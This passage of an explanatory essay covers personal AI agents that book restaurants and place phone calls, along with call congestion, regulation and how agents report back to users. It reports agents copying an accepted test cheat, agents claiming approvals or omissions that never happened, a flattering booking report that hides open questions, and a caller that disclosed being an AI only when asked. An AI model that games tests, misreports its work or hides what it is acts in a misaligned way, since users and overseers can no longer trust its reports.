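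The habit could carry over to a new task. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of agents that had not. The record for the new problem was empty, but the first group still had the earlier cheat in context. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so starting with a new context removed most of the effect.

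The experiments covered only programming problems, the agents were teammates, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Counterparts usually can't see a shared record of each other's shortcuts. But suppose the restaurant's agent can see past bookings in which another agent, without asking the chef, recorded that he had approved a nut-free menu. If the diary accepted those entries, the restaurant's agent has an example and apparent permission to do the same.

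Models differ in how easily they pick up such habits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so no company's models reliably avoid the problem. Mixing models doesn't necessarily keep agents different. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that agents in a group grew more alike over five rounds, including in 16 setups that mixed models.

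### The case for using different models

The simplest argument for mixing models is that one can catch what the other misses. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), teams that mixed models beat the best single model on logic problems, by up to 14 percentage points with eight agents. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) assembled groups of five from 38 models. They chose models whose answers to unrelated questions differed in structure and order, after setting aside differences in length and choice of characters. When deciding by majority vote, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. Two agents can't settle a disagreement by majority vote, but they can ask Ana.

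Agents running on different models may also be less likely to make the same move. In the earlier example of crossed messages, Ana's agent accepted 9 o'clock just as the restaurant's agent offered 7.30. Two copies of one model may be more prone to this because they reason the same way about when to give in. *Theory of Scene* (2026) points out that when an agent tries to predict a counterpart that reasons as it does, it ends up predicting its own choice. A counterpart with a different model breaks that symmetry, though in those tests it helped only when the other model was also capable.

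*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in games where the players couldn't communicate and knew only that they ran on the same model. Several small models did close to the worst possible when the players needed to choose different actions, but did better when the players needed to choose the same one.

### Objections to mixing models

That second result also supports using a shared model. Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best joint outcome in five of the seven kinds of two-player game, apparently because each copy could predict what the other would do. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues likewise found in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) that models from the same family more often picked the same option without talking. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), players had to hunt a stag together without arranging it beforehand.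 Players from four different families never succeeded, while the setting that grouped models by family had a 52% success rate.

However, Ana's agent and the restaurant's can talk. In the stag hunt, even one-word messages greatly increased cooperation between the four families. More capable models may also need less help. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), AI agents wrote programs to play cooperative games with unfamiliar partners. The highest-scoring pair combined a program by GPT-6 Astra with one by Claude Fable 5.1. A shared model can help two agents guess each other's moves, but that is a poor reason to prefer a shared model when the agents can ask each other.

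Groups that mixed models did worse in some of Chugh and colleagues' scheduling tests. But they usually managed to arrange the staff meeting once each agent kept all its conversations in one context, so the worse results had more to do with the harness than with mixing models.

A more serious objection is that the other model may be worse. If the agents have different miss rates, e₁ and e₂, Gorbett and colleagues give the general formula:

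P(both miss) = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

If two copies of a model each miss 10% of errors, and their misses have a correlation of 0.6, then 6.4% of errors get past both. Replacing one copy with a different model that lowers the correlation to 0.4 but misses 20% of errors raises that share to 6.8%, so the pair is more diverse but misses slightly more. Keeping the correlation at 0.6 and halving both miss rates to 5% would reduce the share to 3.1%. Accuracy usually deserves more attention than variety, and a different model is worth having mainly when it is about as accurate as the first.

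None of this helps if the agents don't check each other. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents don't verify a counterpart's factual claims against a source, so a different model may accept the wrong date.

### Can either side find out which model the other uses?

An agent usually can't tell with any certainty whether the other agent runs on the same model. Ana's agent can ask, but the restaurant's agent may not have the answer, may have instructions not to give it, or may answer incorrectly. The product's name may suggest a maker, but a harness can use several models and switch between them without notice. The directories in Shekkizhar and colleagues' study listed what each agent could do, which doesn't identify its model. Chugh and colleagues propose signed messages that would prove which agent sent them and for whom, but these wouldn't reveal the model either. Aharon and colleagues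 note that in real use, the other models are often unknown or outside one's control.

In principle, Ana's agent could estimate the similarity from the other agent's writing. Tieman and Markou's method needs only the models' outputs, but they used repeated answers to 100 prompts. A restaurant booking produces only a few short messages, and the owner's instructions shape them as much as the model does.

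Ana's harness could still check the first model's reading by giving her original request to another maker's model, without showing it that reading. If the two models disagree, the harness could ask Ana about the date. This would catch only errors that the two models don't share.

Gorbett and colleagues describe a test that can expose some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answer. Each model separately judges a statement and its opposite, such as "the dinner is in April" and "the dinner is not in April". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the test revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the data. But two models that consistently read "04/05" as 5 April would accept the first statement and reject the second, so both would pass even if the writer meant 4 May.

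## AI-placed phone calls and the businesses that answer them

Some restaurants take bookings only by telephone, so Ana's agent may have to call them. A message can wait until the restaurant's software processes it, but a call occupies a phone line, and usually a member of staff, while other customers are trying to get through. Calls can therefore do harm even when each one is polite and ends in a correct booking, and much of that harm falls on people outside the conversation.

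### From Duplex to Muse

Google demonstrated Duplex in May 2018 by playing recordings of it booking a haircut and asking a restaurant for a table. The software said "um", and the people who answered gave no sign of knowing they were talking to software. After critics objected, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself. In 2019, Google told the New York Times that people started about a quarter of Duplex calls and stepped in on about 15% of the calls the software started.

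Google then released features that handled only part of a call. TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026) mentions a 2024 feature that waits on hold and another that transcribes phone menus so the user can read the options.

In September 2026, several companies began offering AI agents that handle whole phone calls, within days of one another. Meta extended a test of Muse's calls to US businesses on 16 September, and Instinct, a startup with a rival agent, added calling at about the same time. Google then began an experiment with Gemini on Pixel 11 phones. In *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*, Keverenge (2026) reports that Google extended the experiment to the Pixel 10 in November, and that Grok Bot can already call individuals who have agreed to be called.

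Muse's calling feature left testing on 12 November, but only for paying subscribers in the United States. *Muse тепер може здійснювати дзвінки до компаній США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian retelling of TechCrunch's report from that day, lists the uses Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, had in mind: calling the cable company, the driving licence office, or a restaurant without online booking.

During the September test, people made some of Muse's calls. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) quotes an internal post telling Meta's employees that Muse could now pass a request to "a trained human agent". One tester had shared information assuming that software would make the call, and learned otherwise only afterwards. According to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse AI used human contractors for some calls* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, Meta had switched the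 feature on for half its employees. A contractor negotiating one employee's internet bill made a racist remark during the call. An executive admitted that using human callers without clear disclosure was a mistake, and Meta stopped using them.

In Meta's internal tests, calls succeeded 95% to 98% of the time when people could make them, and much less often when the AI worked alone. Some businesses hung up as soon as they realised the caller was an AI. That may not explain the whole gap, since people are probably also better at handling unexpected questions.

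### How a flood can start without malice

Someone who rings ten restaurants to find a table for six might spend half an hour on it, and will usually stop at the first yes. An AI agent could ring all ten at once while its user works, and keep redialling all evening if a line is engaged. The user may not notice any cost. Owen (2026), in *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you*, puts the cheapest plan at $20 a month for 500 million tokens (the units of text that models process) a week, and notes that TechCrunch's report doesn't explain how calls count against that allowance.

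A small rise in calls can cause a large rise in waiting. Suppose a restaurant has one line and one person to answer it. Calls arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, the person can deal with μ an hour, and everyone holds until their turn. In the standard model of such a queue, the average wait before somebody answers is

W = λ / (μ(μ − λ)).

If calls last three minutes on average, μ is 20 an hour, and the waits are:

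| Calls an hour | Share of the hour the line is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 75% | 9 minutes |
| 17 | 85% | 17 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |

If each call takes three minutes, going from 15 calls an hour to 18 adds only nine minutes of talking but triples the average wait. Calls come in clusters, and the line needs spare time to clear the queue after each one. At 20 calls an hour, the line has no spare time and the queue keeps growing.

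A small share of callers switching to agents is enough to produce those three extra calls. Suppose ten similar restaurants each get 15 calls an hour from people who ring only one restaurant, and 2% of those people switch to agents that ring all ten. Each restaurant then gets 15 × (1 + 0.02 × 9) = 17.7 calls an hour, and the average wait rises from 9 minutes to 23. If slightly under 4% switch, each restaurant gets 20 calls an hour and can't keep up, even though no more people want dinner than before.

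Many small restaurants have no hold queue, so a caller who can't get through hears a busy signal and has to try again. If the line is busy 75% of the time, one attempt in four gets through, and 15 completed calls take about 60 attempts. At 18 completed calls, the line is busy 90% of the time, one attempt in ten gets through, and the calls take about 180 attempts. People facing those odds give up or walk to the restaurant, which reduces the number of attempts, but an agent instructed to keep trying has no such reason to stop.

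Real phone lines get less congested than these formulas predict, because impatient callers hang up and busy staff keep calls short. The calls would also have to be concentrated on a few places to overload them. Ingham (2026), in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*, reports that Muse has more than 11 million users in the United States and Canada. If one in a hundred of them asked for a table each week, and Muse rang ten restaurants every time, it would make 1.1 million calls a week. The United States has roughly a million restaurants, so the average one would get about one extra call a week and hardly notice. But people want the same few restaurants on a Friday, and they ring as soon as the booking line opens.

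### What restaurants report

The best-known complaint comes from Dave Strauss, co-owner of Bouchon Racine, a French restaurant in London recently named the best in the UK, who answers the phone himself from 11 each morning. *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one recent caller sounded very human but slightly off, so Strauss asked whether it was a bot. It replied, "Yes this is an AI booking process." He argued with it and told it never to call again, but found this unsatisfying because it didn't argue back.

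Faisal's account appears to come from the Guardian. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) says the newspaper reported on 28 November that British restaurants were getting automated enquiries by phone and online. Both articles connect the trouble with Muse's UK launch on 24 November, but Muse may well not have made this call. Its calling feature was for US businesses, and Qureshi (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI Can Now Make Phone Calls for You*, notes that even Canadians couldn't use it. Strauss's caller didn't name a product. The story also describes only one call, so it doesn't show that restaurants were flooded with them.

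The reports from New York are mostly not about phone calls. In *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, Barmann (2026) relays an article from Grub Street, a New York food publication. Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of the Golden Steer, says in the article that AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled and the most prone to errors, such as a table for five booked for a party of two. If both sides confirmed five, that is a false agreement of the kind described earlier. Her comparison suggests that she keeps records, but the article gives no figures, and her complaint does not concern phone calls. Other managers complain about seven-paragraph emails demanding compensation for a short wait.

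Software that grabs tables on booking websites is an older problem. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that the New York bar Double Chicken Please began getting bookings from bots soon after it was named the best bar in North America. Staff learned to recognise the accounts by their jumbled email addresses or by repeated bookings for 7 pm every Friday for weeks. The booking platform Resy has since banned bots. Faisal reports that agents had refreshed its pages thousands of times to take every free table, and that sources at Resy said it had banned several accounts that targeted one steakhouse, 4 Charles Prime Rib. Barmann tried to book a newly reopened San Francisco restaurant on the platform OpenTable and found a month of tables gone in about 90 seconds. He suspects bots, though a few thousand people booking at once could have the same effect.

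An AI-placed call takes up staff time even when it achieves nothing, unlike a booking made by a website bot. The two problems are still connected, because taking bookings by phone avoids website bots only as long as bots can't make calls. Jeremy King, who owns Simpson's in the Strand, told reporters that he is going "more analogue", so that diners will get a good table more easily by phoning.

Nobody has published a count of AI calls received by restaurants. Business Quarter notes that there are no comprehensive figures on the disruption in Britain. Meta's success rates reached the press without the number of calls behind them, and they measure how often calls succeeded, rather than how much work the calls caused. The case for expecting floods of AI calls therefore rests on arithmetic and a few anecdotes. Restaurants could collect better evidence with fairly little effort by recording, for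 a month, every caller that identifies itself as an AI.

### Insurers, clinics and public services

Ana's agent can ring ten restaurants because any of them might do, but she has only one insurer to ask about her claim. For organisations like insurers, repeated calls from the same agent are a bigger risk than one request turning into ten calls. An agent could ask about a claim every morning, which a person who had spent 40 minutes on hold would not do.

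AI callers were doing this kind of work before Muse. Infinitus, a US company founded in 2019, sells agents that phone health insurers on behalf of clinics and drug companies, for example, to check what a patient's policy covers. Clinic staff would otherwise make those calls, so the number of calls may not rise at first. It may rise later, once clinics realize they can check every patient's coverage before every visit.

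Long waits are unpleasant, but they help an underfunded contact centre by discouraging people from calling about small things. If AI agents wait on callers' behalf, the wait discourages only the people who still ring for themselves, and they then wait longer behind the agents. Many British doctors' surgeries give out the day's appointments from 8 in the morning, and patients compete to get through. An agent that dials at exactly 8 and redials continuously would get through before most of them, including those too ill to keep trying.

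On 16 November, Tom Loosemore, who helped set up the British government's digital service, warned in *AI Agents Hit The Phones* (2026) that agents could "vastly increase demand across telephony". His opinion, based on little data, was that services probably had a few years to prepare before such agents became common. Muse reached Britain eight days later, but his estimate may still prove right, because Muse's British users can't yet make calls with it.

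### When software picks up

Restaurants increasingly use AI agents to answer their phones too. Futurism, citing a Wired article, lists several companies that sell AI hosts to restaurants, including RestoHost, which answers calls at more than 150 restaurants in Atlanta. When Ana's agent calls one of these restaurants, the two agents speak English to each other over a phone line designed for people.

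The best-known example of such a call is a demonstration from a hackathon in London in February 2025, where two developers had one voice agent call another to arrange a wedding at a hotel. After the agents told each other that they were AIs, they switched from speech to bursts of sound that carried the text as data. The developers had programmed both agents to do this, but a company can't assume that another company's agent will be programmed the same way. Switching to data also wouldn't stop the agents from misunderstanding each other, because they would still be sending the same sentences.

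The first difficulty with ordinary speech is deciding whose turn it is. A voice agent typically waits for a short silence before it speaks, and stops when it hears another voice. Suppose both agents wait 0.7 seconds. After a pause they start together, hear each other, stop together and wait another 0.7 seconds. Two copies of the same software can repeat this for some time, whereas two people soon sort it out. Early computer networks had the same problem with colliding messages, and solved it by making each machine wait a random time. If each agent picks one of four delays at random, they collide again one time in four, and three times in a row only one time in 64.

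AI callers seem able to handle phone menus. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, posted that Muse had called customer service for him, got through the menu, waited on hold, spoke to a human representative and resolved his problem. He works for the company that makes Muse, and people tend to post about calls that go well. Google likewise describes Gemini as getting through menus and waiting on hold until a human representative responds. An AI caller that is waiting for a human might mistake an AI receptionist for another recording and keep waiting. It might also make the opposite mistake and reply to the recorded voice that thanks callers for their patience.

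When an agent leaves a voicemail, the return call can involve a third piece of software, the call screener on the user's phone. Suppose Ana's agent leaves a message asking the restaurant to call her back, and the restaurant's agent does so that evening. TechSpot notes that Pixel phones have been able to answer calls with AI-generated replies for years, and that Apple added automatic call screening in 2025, so Ana's phone may ask the restaurant's agent why it is calling. If the explanation sounds like a sales call, Ana won't pick up, and her agent may keep waiting for a reply without knowing that the restaurant has called.

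The agents on a phone call also have no shared text. Koebler reports that Muse gives its user a transcript and a summary afterwards, but the transcript shows what Muse's software heard, and the restaurant's software makes its own. If the restaurant's agent says the deposit is fifty pounds and Ana's agent hears fifteen, each transcript will look sensible by itself. Saying numbers digit by digit ("one five") would prevent most of these mistakes, as it does for pilots.

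In the cases reported in the press, a person hangs up. When both sides are AI agents, they need a rule for ending the call, just as they do when they write to each other. Without one, they could go on exchanging goodbyes. This wouldn't usually keep other customers from getting through, because most AI receptionists can take several calls at once, but someone would have to pay for the extra minutes.

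### The case for letting agents call

Some people who find phone calls hard or impossible, such as deaf people, people with a severe stammer and people who panic on the phone, may need to book at a restaurant that takes bookings only by phone. Deaf callers have long used relay services, in which an operator speaks for them, and have long complained that businesses hang up because the opening words sound like a sales call. A restaurant that hangs up on every AI voice will hang up on some of the same people.

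In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, and Loosemore suggests that taking a call from Muse could count as one. He also worries that people who simply dislike phoning will misuse the act. A receptionist can't tell the two groups apart, and asking people to prove a disability before they can book dinner would be worse than the misuse.

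Everyone else benefits too, mainly by spending less time on hold. Meta has also argued, in reply to websites that block Muse, that turning away a personal agent means turning away the customer who sent it. This is a good argument when an agent makes one call. But if it calls ten restaurants to book one table, nine of them each spend three minutes on the phone without gaining a customer.

### Disclosure, verified numbers and call limits

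Gemini identifies itself as an AI when it calls. According to Strauss, the agent that rang Bouchon Racine admitted it was an AI only when he asked. Disclosure at the start is fair to the person who answers, and it also saves time. If three agents an hour call the line that already gets 15 ordinary calls, and the staff hear them out, the average wait rises from 9 minutes to 27. If the staff hear "I'm an AI" and hang up within about 15 seconds, the average wait is only 9.5 minutes. But if each agent treats the hang-up as a bad connection and calls five times in all, the average wait is about 12 minutes and the staff hang up 15 times in an hour, so disclosure works much better when the agent doesn't call back after a hang-up.

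Honesty lowers an agent's success rate if some businesses hang up on any caller that admits to being an AI. A company whose agent discloses this at the start of a call will then look worse than a rival whose agent waits until asked. Companies have less reason to delay disclosure if a rule requires all of them to disclose at the start.

Verified numbers would help a business recognise these calls before answering. Large US phone companies have had to sign caller IDs digitally since 2021, under a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The signature shows that the caller has the right to use the number, but not whether the voice is artificial or whom it represents. But if Meta always rang from a few published numbers, a restaurant could send Muse's calls to a separate line, or answer them after the lunchtime rush. The restaurant would still have to rely on the agent's claim that Ana had asked for the table.

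Limits on calls address the cause more directly. The most useful one may be to have the agent call restaurants one at a time and stop at the first with a table. If each restaurant has a one-in-three chance of having one, the agent makes about three calls on average instead of ten. In the earlier example, where 2% of customers switched to agents, the average wait would fall from 23 minutes to under 11. Ana would get her answer a little later, but her agent wouldn't have to tell other restaurants that she no longer wanted their tables.

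A company can also spot duplicate calls that its users can't see. If 40 people ask Muse about the same restaurant on the same Friday, Meta could have it ring once and tell all 40 that the place is full. Google has done something similar with Duplex, which has rung businesses to ask their opening hours so that Google could publish them. But this limits only one company's calls. A restaurant can still get one call each from Muse, Gemini, Instinct and any later assistants, and none of the companies behind them knows how many calls the others have made.

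A charge for each call would work across companies. At 50p a call, ringing ten restaurants would cost Ana £5, and she might well decide to ring only three. Disabled callers would need an exemption, because the charge would make them pay for access that others get free.

### Direct connections, bans and AI receptionists

The cleanest solution is for the agent to use an online booking system instead of phoning. Business Quarter's *Meta brings agentic commerce to Britain* (2026) reports 14 retail and travel partners at Muse's UK launch, including Marks & Spencer, Argos and easyJet. OpenTable is also a partner. On the restaurants' side, Restaurant Online's *HeyGuest partners with OpenTable* (2026) describes an AI concierge that can see OpenTable's live availability and lets guests book, change or cancel. With a connection like that, Ana's agent could check Friday at 7.30 without taking staff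 away from the door.

Connections help least at the businesses most likely to get calls. One use Wang suggested for Muse was calling restaurants without online booking, and some of those restaurants have chosen not to offer it. Strauss says he would get rid of online booking if he could. He would not welcome being asked to connect his diary to Meta to stop its agent from calling.

More websites are banning AI agents. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, summarises a report that JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep agents out of customer accounts, Delta stops them from booking tickets, and Yelp admits only those that pay for its data. Some other blocks seem to be accidental, with anti-fraud systems catching legitimate agents. In 2024, New York regulated services that use bots to book restaurant tables, but Jackson (2026), in *Wait, Are Any of These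 AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, questions how those rules apply to newer AI apps.

A ban on AI agents is harder to enforce by phone than online. Resy can close an account, but a restaurant answering the phone has only a voice and perhaps a number to identify the caller. When Strauss told the bot never to call again, he was talking to one diner's agent, and the next diner's agent may have no record of his request. Online bans could also lead to more calls. If an airline's website blocks an agent that can place calls, the obvious next step is to call the airline.

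An AI receptionist gets rid of the queue because it can answer 18 calls as easily as 15. HospoHub's *AI for Missed Restaurant Calls* (2026) gives October list prices of $249 a month and up for Yelp Host and $399 a month per location for Slang AI's basic plan. A group with five restaurants would pay $1,995 a month for the Slang AI plan. A diner pays $20 a month to have Muse call as many businesses as the plan allows. If restaurants buy receptionists mainly to handle calls from agents, they pay most of the cost of the diner's convenience.

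Human customers don't always like having an AI answer the phone. *An AI-Powered Ninja Turtle Call Bot Leaves a Pizzeria Shell Shocked* (Selvam, 2026) describes a Chicago pizzeria, Cowabunga! Pizza Pies, where an AI playing a Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtle took calls. Customers complained, and many bad reviews followed, though it's unclear how much people objected to the AI and how much to the character. A more careful arrangement would let people reach a person and send only callers that identify themselves as AIs to the software. The software could still pass the most important questions, such as Ana's about the nut allergy, to a person, as HospoHub's guide recommends for anything tricky.

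### The rules in the United States and Britain

In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. A month earlier, calls imitating President Biden's voice had urged New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. Anyone who uses an AI voice to call a mobile phone therefore generally needs consent first, as do many who use one to call homes. FCC rules also require such messages to state at the beginning who is responsible for the call.

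Those rules were designed for mass calls to consumers, and they fit Ana's agent badly. The consent rule mostly doesn't cover a restaurant's landline. It may cover a hairdresser who takes bookings on a mobile, and it isn't clear whether advertising a number for bookings counts as consent to AI calls. The act also forbids using an autodialer to tie up two or more of a business's lines at once, but that ban may not apply when many agents call at the same time. In 2021 the Supreme Court defined an autodialer as equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator, and an agent that looks up a restaurant's number doesn't need one.

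The FCC followed its ruling with a $6 million fine for the political consultant behind the New Hampshire calls. In August 2024 it also proposed requiring callers to disclose AI-generated calls, and exempting people with speech or hearing disabilities from the restrictions when they use AI to speak for them on the phone. That exemption would address part of the objection to hanging up, at least in law. The ruling has been less secure since June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided that federal trial courts don't have to accept the FCC's interpretation of the act, so a judge could disagree with the FCC about AI voices.

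Before Muse arrived, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent several weeks discussing the product with Meta, which then changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers (CMA, 2026). The CMA expects suppliers to explain an agent's limitations and to give users easy control over how much it does without asking. On 16 November, the CMA and the regulators for data protection, financial services and communications wrote to ministers about personal agents.

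The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, says in its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that Meta has committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, so that the regulator can scrutinise the product as it develops. The ICO also told Meta that the wider public, and not only Muse's users, must be able to understand and control how it uses their data. That could matter for calls, because a receptionist whose words end up in a Muse transcript never signed up for the product. The Financial Conduct Authority warned technology companies to check whether their agents provide regulated services such as payments. The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026) reports the authority's view that calling themselves technology providers does not exempt them.

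Nearly all of this protects the person who uses the agent. The CMA has set up a form for customers who have problems with Muse or other agents, but a restaurant owner whose phone line is tied up isn't Meta's customer. Business Quarter also reports that the regulators' demands apply to the companies that supply agents and create no new duties for restaurants that get automated enquiries.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, has an older power that comes closer to covering these calls. Under the Communications Act 2003, it can fine anyone who persistently misuses a phone network in a way that causes others unnecessary annoyance or inconvenience. It has used this power mainly against call centres whose diallers leave people listening to silence. Persistent misuse requires a pattern, which a restaurant that gets one call from Ana's agent couldn't show. A company's logs might contain one, though,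 if its agents call ten restaurants for every table they book.

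## Telling people what their agents have done

After the conversation ends, Ana still has to find out what her agent arranged. Closing the loop means that each principal learns, in time to object, what the agents agreed, who authorised it, what the agents assumed and what is still unresolved. The restaurant's owner is also a principal, so telling only Ana about the booking doesn't close the loop.

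Most messages that people get after a purchase only partly explain what their agents did. A notification ("Your table is booked!") lets Ana know that something happened, but not on what terms. A transcript contains everything the agents wrote, but she would have to find the unanswered question about nuts among thirty friendly messages. A receipt proves that she paid £90, but doesn't show what the kitchen promised. Even a complete report is of little use if it arrives on Friday morning and free cancellation ended on Thursday.

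### A confident report of the wrong booking

The agent that misunderstood the conversation usually writes the report as well. If it wrongly believes that the kitchen has promised to avoid traces of nuts, it will report the promise as fluently as it reports the date. The legal agent wrote this kind of report when it listed documents as "not provided" without having asked for them, as did the specialist when it claimed "Approved and filed" although its lead could find no approval.

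Suppose the restaurant's agent asked for "a £15 deposit" and answered the question about traces of nuts with "Lovely, see you Friday!" Ana's agent might write:

> You're all set for Friday 11 December at 7.30, table for six! The deposit is only £15, and the kitchen will make sure there are no traces of nuts.

A report that exposed the problems would be less pleasant to read:

> The booking is for six people on Friday 11 December at 7.30 pm. The restaurant asked for "a £15 deposit", which I assumed covers the whole table. If it is per head, you will pay £90. I asked whether the kitchen can avoid traces of nuts, and the reply was "Lovely, see you Friday!", so the kitchen hasn't confirmed that it can. You can cancel for free until 6 pm on Thursday.

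If the agent had noticed these problems, it could have asked the restaurant again, so Ana can't count on it to write the second report unprompted. But her harness can require the agent to copy the restaurant's exact words next to each term. Software can then check that the words appear in the transcript, and mark a term as open if the agent supplies none. The software can't tell whether "Lovely, see you Friday!" answers a question about nuts, but Ana can easily see that it doesn't. Shekkizhar and colleagues similarly recommend adding fields to the messages themselves for the source of each piece of information, because they doubt that prompt changes will be enough.

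The report should also quote Ana's request. If she reads "You wrote 04/05, and I booked 5 April", she will spot a mistake that comparing the two agents' records would not reveal.

### Asking before, reporting after, or hearing from the restaurant

Ana can check the booking before her agent commits to it or while she can still cancel. The restaurant can also write to her directly. These arrangements catch different errors:

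| Arrangement | What Ana can catch | What she will probably miss | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her agent asks for approval before it commits | A wrong date, time or price, if the request includes it | Anything her agent misreports, and later mistakes in the diary | An interruption for every booking |
| Her agent reports afterwards, with time to cancel | The same errors, if she reads the report before the deadline | Anything her agent misreports | Less interruption, but she has to remember to read it |
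| The restaurant sends its own confirmation to Ana | A missing booking, or a time or deposit that differs from her agent's report | Promises that nobody entered in the diary | A second message to compare with the first |

Approval is the only one of the three that prevents a commitment, which matters most when Ana can't get her money back. But Ana approves 7.30 before the restaurant's agent writes to the diary, so she can't tell at that point that it will write 8.30 instead. She may also lose the table because she is in a meeting when the request arrives.

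Cancelling afterwards fits better with how people use agents, since Ana can go through several reports together in the evening. But if her agent has told the restaurant that she would pay £20 a head, the restaurant will still know that after she cancels. Cancellations are also a problem for restaurants, and the co-owner of the Golden Steer already complains that AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled.

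A confirmation from the restaurant is the best check on an agent that claims to have booked a table when it hasn't. The check works only if booking software fills in the message from the restaurant's diary. If the restaurant's agent writes the message from memory, it may give 7.30 when the diary has 8.30. Software that works out the weekday from the date would also catch the agents' mistake about "Friday 12 December", because it would print "Saturday 12 December" and Ana would notice the different day.

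The confirmation also has to reach Ana without passing through her agent. Meta lets users decide whether Muse may read their email, and many will allow it because it makes the agent more useful. If Muse then reads the restaurant's message and tells Ana "They've confirmed", she is again relying on one agent's report. An agent with its own email address, which Dots will soon have, might give the restaurant that address instead of Ana's, and she would never see the confirmation.

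A temporary hold like the one described earlier combines some of these advantages if it expires at 6 unless Ana accepts the terms herself. She doesn't lose the table while she is busy, and her silence doesn't commit her to anything. The restaurant takes on the risk, because it may turn away another party at 5 and then have an empty table at 6.

### Approval fatigue

Every arrangement that relies on Ana's attention gets weaker as she uses it more. If her agent asks for approval five times a week and one request in 100 contains an error, she will go about 20 weeks between errors. By then, tapping "approve" will probably have become a habit.

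Programmers who use AI agents described this habit in interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts, and some stopped reviewing because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information. The study therefore warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust. For example, a harness might record that Ana "always accepts £20 deposits" when she had approved them only because she was tired.

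Some users turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to the trouble in 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions went through automatically, for example because the user had switched on "YOLO mode", which allows everything, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves any code hidden inside.

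Ana could face the same difficulty with a button marked "Pay £15 deposit", because she would need to see an earlier message to tell whether it means £15 a head. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that an agent's action may not contain what a person needs to know to judge it. It also cites work showing that an agent may carry out a different action from the one the user approved.

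Asking for permission less often would help, but the existing methods suit programming better than bookings. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code showed 84% fewer permission prompts when it could act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can't affect anything outside. Ana's agent can't make a booking inside a sandbox, because a booking always affects somebody else.

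Ana could instead approve a plan, such as any table on Friday between 7 and 8 with a deposit of up to £20 a head, which would take one decision rather than several. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review which found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. For example, she might not have meant to allow a £20 deposit she can't get back.

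Another option is to have a second model review the requests. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) evaluated five commercial agents and found that this was often the only alternative to asking the user every time, and that users might have little or no control over the reviewer. A second model could catch a £25 payment when the limit is £20, but it would have more trouble with the allergy if it interpreted the conversation the same way as the first model.

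Most of this evidence comes from people who use agents for programming and see far more prompts than Ana would. It also concerns requests for permission, so it is only indirect evidence of how well people would check a summary of a conversation they never saw. Ana knows when she wants dinner, so she can spot a wrong date more easily than most programmers can tell what a long command will do. But this doesn't help her notice that the summary leaves out the kitchen.

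Better-worded prompts might help the user make better use of her attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo an action. In the experiment designed for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies*, the prompts describe the action without recommending approval. A prompt such as "Deposit £90, no refund after Thursday" does both, unlike "Great news, I got you a table! Shall I confirm?"

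### What Muse, Dots and Gemini ask and report

The makers of the main personal agents rely on both approvals and reports. Meta's Muse asks the user before it sends an email or buys anything, and tells them when something changes. According to Axios, a separate system called Sentinel allows an action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Meta also gives users an audit trail of everything Muse has done and plans to do.

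OpenAI leaves more of the choice to the user. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for the 29 September launch of Dots say that users define what their dot can do on its own, and that the dot can bring results back for review. Since late October, some American subscribers have also been able to get updates from their dot by text message. *Getting started with your dot* adds that users can pause it at any time.

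Purchases get extra protection. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists them among the actions that may need additional review, along with sending messages, deleting files and sharing health information. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that American Plus subscribers can now use Wallet, which completes purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval. Google's Gemini has the live call transcript and confirming tap described earlier.

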